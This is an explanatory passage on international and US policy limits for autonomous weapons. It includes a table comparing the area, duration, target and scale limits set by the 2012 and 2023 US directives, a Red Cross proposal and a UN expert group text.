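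A separate UN initiative, the New Agenda for Peace, called for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. Just Security reported in July 2026 that governments had made modest progress but had not met the main goals, partly because they disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. The experts were still debating draft text in 2025. They work by consensus, so any government can block a stricter version.

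The table compares the limits in the two directives and the two international texts. The directives' limits on targets apply only to weapons that use the local-defense exemption.

| Text | Area | Duration | Targets | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US directive, 2012 | No stated limit | As commanders and operators intend | Not humans | No stated limit |
| US directive, 2023 | As commanders and operators intend | As commanders and operators intend | Materiel | No separate limit |
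| Red Cross proposal, 2021 | Limited | Limited | Military objects, not people | Limited |
| UN expert group, 2023 | Limited when necessary | Limited when necessary | Limited when necessary | Limited when necessary |

The US directive has moved closer to the international proposals on limiting area. It still has no separate limit on scale, though commanders could set one as one of its "other relevant environmental and operational constraints." Scale matters especially for a network, because launchers can all act on the same mistake even when each stays within its assigned area and time.

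None of the four texts sets its limits in kilometers, minutes or shots. A single number is unlikely to suit both a ship's gun and a missile battery in a desert. But without numbers, the US rule on area and time could be satisfied by a permission that covers 20 kilometers for ten minutes or one that covers 370 kilometers for a month, as long as a commander intended it.
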